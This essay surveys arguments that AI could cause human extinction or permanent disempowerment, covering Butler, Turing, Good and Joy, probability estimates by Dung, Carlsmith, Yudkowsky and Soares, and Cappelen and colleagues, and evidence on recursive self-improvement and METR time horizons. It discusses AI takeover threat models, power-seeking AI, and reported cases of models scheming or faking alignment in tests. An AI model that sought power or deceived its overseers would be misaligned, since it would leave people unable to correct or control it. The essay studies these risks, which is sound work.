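# Human extinction from artificial intelligence: the argument, the expert warnings and the case for acting now

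## What extinction and permanent disempowerment mean, and where the worry came from

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things for which people need intelligence, such as writing, planning or proving theorems. Some researchers argue that AI could one day kill every human being, or leave people alive but permanently without a say in their own future, and that preventing this is one of the most urgent tasks today. Others think the danger is remote, or that discussing it distracts from the harm AI already does. A version of the worry appeared in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, before the computer was invented, and much of what people now argue about was in print by 2000.

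### The terms

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a huge set of numbers rather than from rules written by a programmer. These numbers are set by an automatic process called training, in which a computer runs the model on enormous amounts of text and many practice tasks, repeatedly adjusting the numbers to improve the model's score a little. Nobody picks the numbers by hand, which is one reason developers cannot tell what a model will do just by looking at them.

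An AI agent is a model with tools and some freedom to use them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, contrast a system that answers a question and stops with one that chooses its own intermediate steps, acts, checks the result and continues without approval at every stage. They treat this as an engineering distinction that doesn't assume the system is conscious. Alignment means making an AI's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. A system without it is misaligned. A superintelligence would be an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. This is a higher bar than "artificial general intelligence". In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours uses that term to mean AI that can compete with people on almost all cognitive tasks, or at least on the most valuable ones.

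Extinction means the death of every human being. Permanent disempowerment means that people survive but lose for good the ability to steer their own future. Existential catastrophe is a wider term that covers extinction and any other loss of humanity's prospects that is equally permanent and comparably severe.

Suppose the AI systems running power, payments and food distribution fail together worldwide, and a billion people die before anyone restores them. If the survivors rebuild, this is the worst disaster in history, but humanity recovers. If everyone dies instead, it is extinction. If the survivors rebuild only by handing every important decision to machines that no one can later overrule or replace, it is permanent disempowerment, even if everyone is well fed from then on. If the damage is so severe that the survivors can never rebuild, that is also an existential catastrophe, although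 people are still alive and no machine rules them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a similar line in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. He counted a world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade, as "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover, though he added that endurable did not mean acceptable. An event belongs in the worse class if humanity could never recover from it, whatever the death toll.

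This makes extinction hard to argue for. People live scattered over the whole planet, and some of them depend very little on modern infrastructure. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, it is therefore not enough to explain how AI might wreck global institutions; one must also explain how the survivors might die. Permanent disempowerment is hard to argue for because people often delegate decisions while keeping the means to take them back, so growing dependence on machines proves little by itself. The claim has to be that people have permanently lost those means. No one can observe that the loss is permanent, because a society that has failed to recover after fifty years may still recover later.

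Humanity will die out eventually, if only when the universe can no longer support life, so the philosopher Hilary Greaves argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the catastrophe is premature extinction, not extinction as such. Most people who worry about extinction from AI mean the extinction of humans, but Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk referred to the annihilation of "Earth-originating intelligent life". ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) still uses that phrase to explain existential risk in *Extinction of the human species*. An AI that killed every human would itself be intelligent life that began on Earth, so whether the event met the definition, read literally, would depend on what the AI did afterwards.

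### "Secular apocalypse"

Writers sometimes call this prospect a secular apocalypse, meaning an end of humanity that has natural or technical causes and is not followed by judgement or redemption. The Greek word *apokálypsis* means an unveiling, and in the religious versions the end of the world reveals something and leads to something further, usually a kingdom for the righteous. In *Apocalypse without Kingdom*, the twentieth-century German philosopher Günther Anders used the term "naked apocalypse" for an end that consists of mere downfall, with nothing after it. He was writing about the atomic bomb, but the description applies to AI with little change.

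The historian Thomas Moynihan argues in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* that an apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe, whereas extinction ends it, because the creatures who cared about right and wrong are gone and the physical world carries on without them. On this view the fear of extinction is modern, though Moynihan grants that older religious expectations can still influence it.

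"Secular apocalyptic" also has a looser sense that is easily confused with the one defined above. *Apocalypse without God*, a study of secular apocalyptic thought, describes how Nazism led scholars to fear that apocalyptic hopes were invading politics. The phrase there describes a movement and its members' hopes, whereas the sense defined above describes an event, and whether that event could happen does not depend on the temperament of the people who expect it. That sense also fits extinction much better than disempowerment, which might happen without any downfall that people would notice.

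### From Butler to the present

The worry about disempowerment came before the worry about extinction. In June 1863, less than four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* appeared, the English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name Cellarius. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever as animals descend from simpler animals, with usefulness to people taking the place of natural selection. He wrote that people were giving machines more and more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which would in time be to them what intellect had been to humans. He concluded that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man".

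Butler expected the machines to treat people kindly rather than kill them, as a sensible farmer treats cattle, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build their young. People would probably be better off than before. The letter is satirical, and its remedy is to destroy every machine at once, but Butler made a serious point when he added that if people find they cannot do this, their servitude has already begun. His comparison with cattle also contains a serious argument, that humans are safe as long as machines cannot reproduce without them. Butler allowed that this might one day change. He later worked the letter into his novel *Erewhon* (1872).

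Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, had *Erewhon* in mind when he took up the subject in 1951. Butler's machines needed ages and human breeders to develop, but Turing expected faster progress because he was thinking of computers that could learn. In a passage that Muehlhauser (2012) quotes in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about AI risk, Turing judged that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". He added that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, but did not say what they would do with it.

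The mechanism came from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes. In 1965 Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good concluded that this would cause an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine, he wrote, would be "the last invention that man need ever make". The modern idea of recursive self-improvement descends from this argument.

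That famous line is often quoted without its ending, including in organism.earth's collection of Good's quotes. A fuller version, in a book excerpt on Bookmate, includes Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Most of today's debate about alignment is about that condition. Good opened by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

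By 2000 the worry had reached people who built computers. Bill Joy, a founder of Sun Microsystems and its chief scientist, published a long essay in *Wired* called *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) and argued that all three are dangerous because their products can copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, a self-copying robot or microbe can become many. This removes the protection on which Butler's joke relied, since a machine that can reproduce no longer needs people to build more of it. Joy also feared that knowledge alone would be enough to use these technologies, without the rare materials and large plants that had kept nuclear weapons in the hands of states.

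Joy's essay also describes both extinction and permanent disempowerment, each borrowed from someone else. The extinction scenario comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who imagined humans dying out through a market rather than an attack, as robot industries bid up the price of matter, energy and space until biological humans could no longer afford to live. The disempowerment scenario comes from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people but whose argument Joy thought he had to face. In Kaczynski's account, people let machines decide more and more because the machines decide better, without anyone seizing power or handing it over. Eventually the system is too complicated for humans to run, and switching it off would amount to suicide.

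When Joy raised these concerns with his friend Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer, Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. This doesn't answer Kaczynski's scenario, in which the danger comes from people getting used to the changes, though it may reassure someone who fears a sudden attack. Joy proposed "relinquishment", meaning that societies should agree not to pursue some kinds of knowledge at all, and he cited the American decision to give up biological weapons as proof that it could happen.

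Academic institutions followed slowly. In 2012 a philosopher, a scientist and a software engineer proposed a centre at Cambridge to study "extinction-level" risks from technology. CSER's *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*, which announced the proposal, took Good's paper as its starting point. Two years later Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. He began by observing that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that the fate of humans might come to depend on a machine in the same way. Hardly any of the book's ideas were new, but Bostrom joined them into one argument, that a machine could be dangerous without hating people if it had great ability and a goal that left them out. He also went through the ways of controlling such a machine one at a time, looking for where each would fail. Brundage (2015), reviewing the book for the journal *Futures*,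 found it markedly clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than the earlier literature.

For some years after that, mainly specialists discussed the subject. It reached a wide public in 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, left Google and began to speak openly about the danger, as AP News recounts in *AI Apocalypse?* (2025). More than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Public attention has risen and fallen since then. In March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy suggested in *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* that people had moved on to using AI for work, school and planning birthday parties.

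### Possible, likely, and worth acting on now

Joy asked whether humanity shouldn't proceed with great caution if its own extinction was "a likely, or even possible, outcome" of technology. The question combines three claims that each need their own evidence: that the catastrophe could happen, that it probably will, and that people ought to do something about it now.

Calling extinction possible means that some chain of events leads to it and that nothing known rules the chain out. This is the weakest of the claims, but it still needs evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that every link needs separate support: that a dangerous process starts, that it spreads, that attempts to stop it fail, and that people cannot recover. For example, an AI's proof of a hard theorem shows that it can do mathematics, but is little evidence that anything could reach every human settlement on Earth.

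To say that it is likely takes a number, or at least a rough size, along with a stated outcome and a stated period. Here a bit of notation from the same paper helps. Let *C* be a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation in which AI plays a part, and let *Q* be the chance that, if *C* happens, humanity still avoids every permanent ending. Then:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + P(existential catastrophe without *C*)

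If, for illustration, the chance of *C* is 10% and the chance of recovering from it is 90%, the first part of the sum is 1%. Two people can therefore agree on how dangerous AI is and still differ tenfold on extinction, because one thinks humanity is more likely to recover. The last term covers scenarios like Kaczynski's, in which people gradually lose control without any disaster. People who imagine only sudden disasters, such as explosions and plagues, will leave this term out and underestimate the total.

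Writers in this field have long used loose numbers. Joy cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". Leslie was considering every danger to the species, and Kurzweil did not say what would count as making it through, so neither figure is an estimate of the risk from AI.

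The most common sceptical reply is that similar predictions have failed before. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), a sceptic lists earlier ways in which industrial technology was expected to end civilisation (nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming) and adds AI as the latest. The failed predictions are a fair reason to trust confident forecasters less, but they don't show that such a catastrophe is impossible. They are also weaker evidence against extinction than they look, because nobody would be left to record a prediction of extinction that came true. They count more against milder forecasts, such as worldwide famine, which many people would have survived to record.

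How much priority the risk deserves depends on more than its probability. 80,000 Hours calls the challenges from advanced AI the most pressing problems facing humanity, partly because of the size of the stakes and partly because it believes that work on them can make a difference and that only a few thousand people are doing it. Those two claims about the work could be false even if the claims about AI itself are true. Someone could rank the risk above everything else at a one in a hundred chance of catastrophe, because of what would be lost, or rank it last at one in two, having concluded that nothing anyone does will change the odds.

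## The argument set out as premises

Warnings about AI are often told as stories, which makes it hard to say exactly where one disagrees. Some philosophers have instead written the argument as a list of premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion can say which premise they think is false.

### Dung's four premises

Leonard Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. He uses "disempower" more widely than most people do, to include extinction, which he thinks is the likeliest form it would take. Four of his premises need defending:

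1. By 2100, people will be able to build AI that is capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
2. If they are able to build it, they will.
3. If they build it, some of it will be misaligned.
4. If some of it is misaligned, some of that misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity.

Dung counts an AI as capable of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed when it tried. So once a capable AI tries, humanity loses more or less by definition. Only the date is left open, because an AI that tried in 2099 might not succeed until 2101. Each premise after the first assumes that the one before it is true, so anyone who accepts all four has to accept the conclusion.

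His reasons are the pace of AI progress, the money and military power at stake, the difficulty of giving an AI exactly the goals its makers intend, and the usefulness of power for almost any goal. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that racing to build such systems first could also lower safety standards, making misalignment more likely.

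By that definition, an AI that people could stop is not "capable". Someone who thinks that people would notice a rogue AI and shut it down is therefore objecting to Dung's first premise, not to the end of his argument. Readers who accept the first premise because machines keep getting better at things may be agreeing to a weaker claim than he needs.

The premises are also in some tension. Dung expects misalignment partly because many companies and states could eventually build such AI, and all of them would have to align it successfully. But a larger number of powerful AIs would also make it harder for any one of them to overpower everybody else, including the other AIs.

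Dung invites readers to treat the argument as a sum in probability and to supply their own numbers. With a vertical bar for "given", the rule is:

P(disempowerment by 2100) ≥ P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3)

Someone who thinks each premise is 70% likely, given the ones before it, gets 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. This is a minimum because humanity could also lose control in ways the premises leave out. For example, a terrorist group might direct an AI to attack humanity.

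### Carlsmith's six steps

Joseph Carlsmith had already estimated probabilities for a longer version of the argument while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see how gaining power would affect those plans. Carlsmith estimates how likely such systems are to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 by giving each step a probability, assuming the earlier steps have happened.

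| Step, by 2070 | Chance, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power against their makers' intentions than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
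| The problem grows until AI has permanently disempowered nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith devotes two separate steps to the possibility that people see trouble coming and deal with it, which Dung leaves implicit in the word "capable". He expected many smaller failures before any that caused a trillion dollars of damage, about six times that of Hurricane Katrina, and these would give people time to react. Even after damage on that scale, he thought it more likely than not that the problem would stop short of disempowering everyone.

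Carlsmith published these numbers in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. At least one early reader thought the total was too low, commenting on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that a 5% risk means being 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed far too confident. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note putting his overall estimate above 10%. He gave no reason in the note and left the numbers for the six steps unchanged.

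Modest increases in a few steps can double the total. If the two steps at 40% rise to 57% and nothing else changes, the total is 10.4%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every step, he got totals from about 1% to about 40%. He admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood, but he stood by his judgement that the risk was disturbingly large.

### Yudkowsky and Soares: near certainty

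Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, would put much higher numbers in the lower half of that table. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that any superintelligence built with methods anything like today's will kill every human being. This is a stronger claim than Carlsmith's, which is about disempowerment rather than extinction.

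They are close to certain that such an AI would have goals nobody intended, that pursuing those goals would leave no room for people, and that people would lose the fight. They are less certain that anyone will build it, and the book is largely an attempt to persuade governments to prevent it. A summary in *IABIED Book Review* is a little milder than the book's title. In it, superintelligence arrives this century if current trends continue, and its values are "strange" and "alien" because its makers, who meant no harm, could not do better.

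Suppose someone gives 95% to each of the three claims about what happens after a superintelligence exists. The chance that everyone dies if someone builds one is then 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. Survival therefore depends almost entirely on not building it. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop development, while someone with Carlsmith's numbers might reasonably work on making the systems safer.

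Near certainty requires much stronger evidence than a 5% risk does, and critics say the book doesn't provide it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) write that a reader would expect a book with that title to be full of evidence, and that it isn't. They run an AI company and so have an interest in the answer, but the complaint is fair against anyone who claims to be nearly sure. Carlsmith, despite his own worries, also disputes one of the book's central arguments. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he sketches a way to control the motivations and options of powerful AIs well enough to use them safely. Much of his disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is about how close an AI's values must be to human values before people can live with it.

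### Four ways to survive

Most of these writers ask what would have to happen for AI to destroy humanity, but *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) examines what would have to happen for humanity to survive. It starts from an argument with only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and the paper describes two ways each could be false.

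Cappelen and colleagues describe four stories in which humanity survives. AI might never become extremely powerful, either because the science is too hard (a "technical plateau") or because humanity bans the research (a "cultural plateau"). If extremely powerful AI does arrive, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity ("alignment"), or people might be able to reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying them ("oversight"). Cappelen and colleagues compare these stories to stacked slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but humanity is destroyed only if a hole goes all the way through the stack.

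This shifts some of the burden of proof to sceptics who dismiss stories about disaster as speculation, because it is also speculative to assume that a worldwide ban will last or that a safety system will never fail.

To get a probability of destruction, one multiplies the chances that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If every story has a 50% chance of failing, the risk is

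0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, or 6.25%.

If every story has a 90% chance of failing, it is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.6561, or about 66%.

A "strong optimist", who gives every story only a 10% chance of failing, puts the chance of destruction at one in ten thousand. The pessimist's figure is 6,561 times higher, but the optimist's chance of survival is only about three times the pessimist's, at 99.99% against 34%. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly apply the factor of 6,561 to survival.

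They reject the strong optimist's numbers and conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". They point out that to get the risk down to 5%, even someone who is 80% sure that extremely powerful AI will never arrive has to be 75% sure that alignment or oversight would work, since 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

That 5% and Carlsmith's estimate measure different things. Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years, and they count it as destruction if the population collapses or people lose the ability to make meaningful choices. They don't count cases where AI holds political power but leaves people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. The long period also makes a technical plateau harder to believe in. Giving it a 50% chance means predicting that AI research may well stall for thousands of years, which is a far bolder forecast than a few slow decades.

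### Svarc's defence of alignment

Cappelen and colleagues argue that powerful AIs will have goals that conflict with those of at least some people. In *Defending Alignment*, Rory Svarc (2025), a researcher at Arb Research, replies that this gives too little reason to doubt the alignment story, because the same is true of countries. Countries favour their own citizens, plan far ahead and get into serious conflicts with outsiders, but this alone is little reason to expect them to wipe out humanity. A good argument for that would need a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons and an account of the people likely to control them.

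He makes a similar point about instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same intermediate ones, such as power. A father needs some power and money to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that getting more is always his best option. Svarc argues that Cappelen and colleagues need the much stronger claim that, for a wide range of goals, an AI does best by pursuing power even if this destroys humanity. He also finds their evidence weak. To cast doubt on a training method based on human feedback, they cite a list of alignment failures that DeepMind collected, but half of the examples are older than the method.

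The same challenge applies to Dung's fourth premise, though Dung tries to answer it. He argues that taking control would bring an AI resources and remove the people most likely to interfere with it, and that a sufficiently capable AI would give up little by doing so. Svarc's father would give up more, because seizing power would damage his other goals. Whether an AI would have such goals depends on how people train it and can't be worked out by logic alone.

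In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept much of this. They had never claimed to prove that alignment will fail, only to give reasons for being less confident in it. They add that peace between countries depends partly on deterrence, and that people may have no way to deter an AI far more powerful than they are. They also cite newer examples of leading AI models scheming or pretending to be aligned during tests. These answer the complaint about old evidence, but behaving badly in a test is still far from destroying humanity.

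If Svarc persuaded someone to raise the chance that alignment works from 50% to 90%, and the other three stories stayed at 50%, the risk would fall from 6.25% to 1.25%. That would still be 125 times the strong optimist's risk.

### Problems with multiplying guesses

This kind of calculation can go wrong in a way Yudkowsky calls the "multiple stage fallacy". Many people are reluctant to call anything about the future more than 90% likely. If they never go above 90% on any step, the result can't be higher than about 35% for an argument with ten steps, or about 12% for one with twenty. The result then depends on how many steps they divide the argument into.

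Carlsmith knew about this problem and tried a version with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also came to about 5%. This is weak reassurance, since he admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. But he also gave a good reply in the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, which was that refusing to divide a claim into parts can hide how many separate things must be true for it to hold. The survival stories have the same weakness as the six steps, because each added story lowers the estimated risk. A fifth story with a 50% chance of failing cuts the estimate from 6.25% to about 3%.

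It is also easy to forget that each probability is the chance that a survival story fails given that the earlier ones have failed. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless about AI, and each story has a 10% chance of failing in the careful world and a 90% chance in the careless one. The chance that all four fail is then about 33%, halfway between the strong optimist's 0.01% and the pessimist's 65.61%. Ignoring the condition gives only 6.25%, because each story taken singly has a 50% chance of failing. If both plateaus fail, the world is very probably the careless one, so the chance that alignment fails too is 89%. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, also thinks that the survival-story model can make the risk look too low, and argues that someone with no reason to lean either way should arrive at a higher estimate than the model first seems to give.

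Other errors come from what a list leaves out. Carlsmith's steps describe one kind of route to catastrophe. He called the product of their probabilities a lower bound and said he would add a percentage point or two for similar routes that didn't quite fit. Soares objected that it may be more natural to think of the risk as many alternative routes than as one long chain. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes a related complaint, that Carlsmith asks whether humanity can avoid a catastrophe when he could have asked whether it can reach a state where catastrophe is very unlikely. If reaching that state takes five steps, each with an 80% chance of success, the chance of reaching it is only 33%. Failing to reach it isn't yet a catastrophe, but the same mild doubts about each step make the future look dangerous in this version and fairly safe in Carlsmith's.

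Listing routes to disaster can exaggerate the risk for a similar reason. Someone who thinks of ten independent disasters, and is reluctant to call any of them less than 3% likely, ends up with a 26% chance that at least one will happen, even if none of them is very plausible.

Even a correctly calculated probability can be hard to interpret. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates estimates the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, but warns that averages mislead when the uncertainty about each step covers several orders of magnitude. Bates prefers to say that the true risk is more likely than not below 3%. That may be right, but a passenger told that a plane is probably safe but might be very unsafe still needs the average risk to decide whether to board. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compares the problem to predicting the roll of a die after seeing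 only three of its six sides. The uncertainty comes partly from the roll and partly from not knowing what is on the other sides, and a single percentage combines the two.

Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, proposes using both kinds of list together. A list of premises gives a lower bound on the risk because it leaves out some ways humanity could be destroyed, while a list of survival stories gives an upper bound because it leaves out some ways humanity could survive. This works only if the estimates for the listed items are sound. Someone who overestimates the probability of each of Carlsmith's steps can easily get a "lower bound" that is higher than the real risk.

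Dung gives an example of a missing survival story, in which there are many superhuman AIs, perhaps all misaligned, but none can take over because the others would stop it. Something similar may explain why no human has destroyed humanity so far. Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a fifth story, but note that the AIs might fight instead of bargaining, and that it might be easy for misaligned AIs to destroy people even if there were aligned ones too.

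They accept that their figure is an upper bound but doubt that it is much too high. They compare it to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. Someone who has thought about illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter has covered most of the reasons for staying away, even if the list isn't complete. The comparison makes their method look more reliable than it is, because people have seen many friends miss parties but nobody has seen a species live through the arrival of machines more capable than itself.

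Dung also suggests using the bounds to test each other. If someone's lower bound is higher than their upper bound, at least one of the estimates is wrong. Carlsmith's revised figure for the chance that AI permanently disempowers humanity by 2070 is more than 10%, while even odds for each survival story give only a 6.25% chance that AI destroys humanity over the next few thousand years. Anyone who accepts both has this problem, unless they expect that in many of Carlsmith's cases people would lose political control but still run their own lives.

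## Whether such powerful systems will be built

In two of Cappelen and colleagues' four survival stories, extremely powerful AI is never built, either because the science is too hard or because humanity bans the research. Carlsmith's first two steps concern the opposite possibility, that people will be able to build such systems and will have strong incentives to do so. Most of the useful evidence on both points is newer than his 2021 estimates.

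### How AI could speed up its own development

Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion did not specify how much better each machine would be than the last or how long it would take to build. The dispute about recursive self-improvement is now mostly about these two questions. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the term for an AI that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and says that no system can do this yet. Others use it for any AI that helps to build better AI, which then helps more, and this is already happening.

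Researchers improve AI models in a cycle. They have an idea, write code to test it, run an experiment on expensive chips, study the result and choose what to try next. When enough ideas have worked, the company trains a new model, which can take months. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop between AI and AI research into three links. Better AI does more research work, more research work increases total research effort (which also needs chips for experiments), and more effort produces better AI. One weak link can stop progress from becoming self-accelerating.

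When AI improves AI, progress accelerates only if research speeds up by more than the remaining work gets harder. Suppose the first doubling of an AI's research ability takes 12 months. Each doubling makes research *s* times as fast, but it also uses up the easier ideas, so the next doubling takes *h* times as much work. Each doubling therefore takes *h*/*s* times as long as the one before. If *s* is 2 and *h* is 1.5, the doublings take 12 months, 9 months, 6.75 months and so on, and their total never exceeds 48 months. In this model, ability would become infinite within four years. Physical limits would stop it long before that, but this is roughly what people mean by an intelligence explosion. If *h* is 3 instead, the doublings take 12, 18 and 27 months, so progress slows down even though AI is still improving AI.

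Work that AI cannot speed up limits *s*. *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Under this rule, the part of a job that cannot be sped up limits how fast the whole job can go. If half of all research time goes on thinking and coding and the other half on waiting for experiments, AI that thinks and codes ten times as fast makes the whole process only about 1.8 times as fast, since 1 / (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8. AI that is a hundred times as fast raises the total to just under 2, which is the upper limit. The improvement from ten to a hundred gives an *s* of only about 1.1, so even a small increase in difficulty would slow the loop.

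Experiments are a serious obstacle because they need hardware. Huxiu notes that training a large model takes months and gigawatts of electricity, and that companies need years to build new data centres. AI might get round this by designing smaller experiments or choosing them better. Rendall and colleagues add that AI could also improve chips and their large-scale manufacture, which would make the supply of computing power part of the loop. But building a factory would still take much longer than writing a program.

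### Thorstad's objections and the researchers' own doubts

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion would require very fast growth sustained for a long time, and that such an unusual claim needs unusually good evidence. Rendall and colleagues list the paper among what might be the strongest pieces on the sceptical side.

One of Thorstad's reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. Computer chips are the standard example, since doubling the number of components on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Thorstad also expects bottlenecks and physical limits, and argues that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the resources spent on it. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, computing power has grown exponentially while performance has improved roughly in a straight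 line. He also finds the arguments on the other side weak. The philosopher David Chalmers, for example, relies on the assumption that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent machines, and Thorstad sees little reason to believe it.

The chip example shows that *h* is greater than 1, which hardly anyone denies, but an explosion only requires *s* to be greater than *h*. Chips kept improving for decades because the industry kept hiring researchers, and AI that can do research would be a cheap way to get more of them. Whether progress is "a straight line" also depends on the scale. Every 400 points on the chess rating scale multiply a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad's best point, that nobody had shown that *s* would stay greater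 than *h*, still stands.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates from the best data then available that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. Naam is a futurist who is usually very optimistic about technology, and he expects AI to progress extremely fast compared with nearly any other invention. He admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

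AI researchers disagree as well. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from universities and the companies that build the most capable models, in August and September 2025. Twenty named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Yet 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven researchers mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas, and many of them expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought that AI could easily produce ideas and that the hard part was telling which ones were good.

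Most company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take a breakthrough to remove. One company researcher had for years watched confident objections turn out to be false. Sceptics answered that companies depend on investors and so have reason to exaggerate. Both could be right, and people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to leave a university for a company. Of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited, 25 took part, and ten of the 25 were found through personal contacts and recommendations, so the proportions may not hold for AI researchers in general.

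### Time horizons

The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined a model's "50%-task-completion time horizon" as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and gave the same tasks to the models. A model with a ten-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a person ten hours, but it fails at half of the tasks of that length, so nobody can safely leave it alone with a day's work.

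Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR (2026), and have since grown faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best model in March 2025 had a horizon of about an hour, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, after another 22 months.

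The 27 hours are much less certain than the trend. Earlier in 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to see how much such uncertainty mattered. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. He could not test whether METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, in which case the doubling time itself could be wrong.

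Forecasters have struggled to keep up with the trend. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra of METR guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours), up from five, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative. The 27 hours measured in November is close to her original guess, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

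A more serious doubt is whether success at these tasks carries over to research. Companies train models heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check, and these are also the easiest problems to put in a test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that improvement had sped up on three measures, but these mostly cover programming and mathematics, and it warned that progress elsewhere might not have sped up as much. METR has therefore begun to test judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at test design, which METR rated "clearly below the bar" a year ago and now rates "borderline above the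 bar" for newer models.

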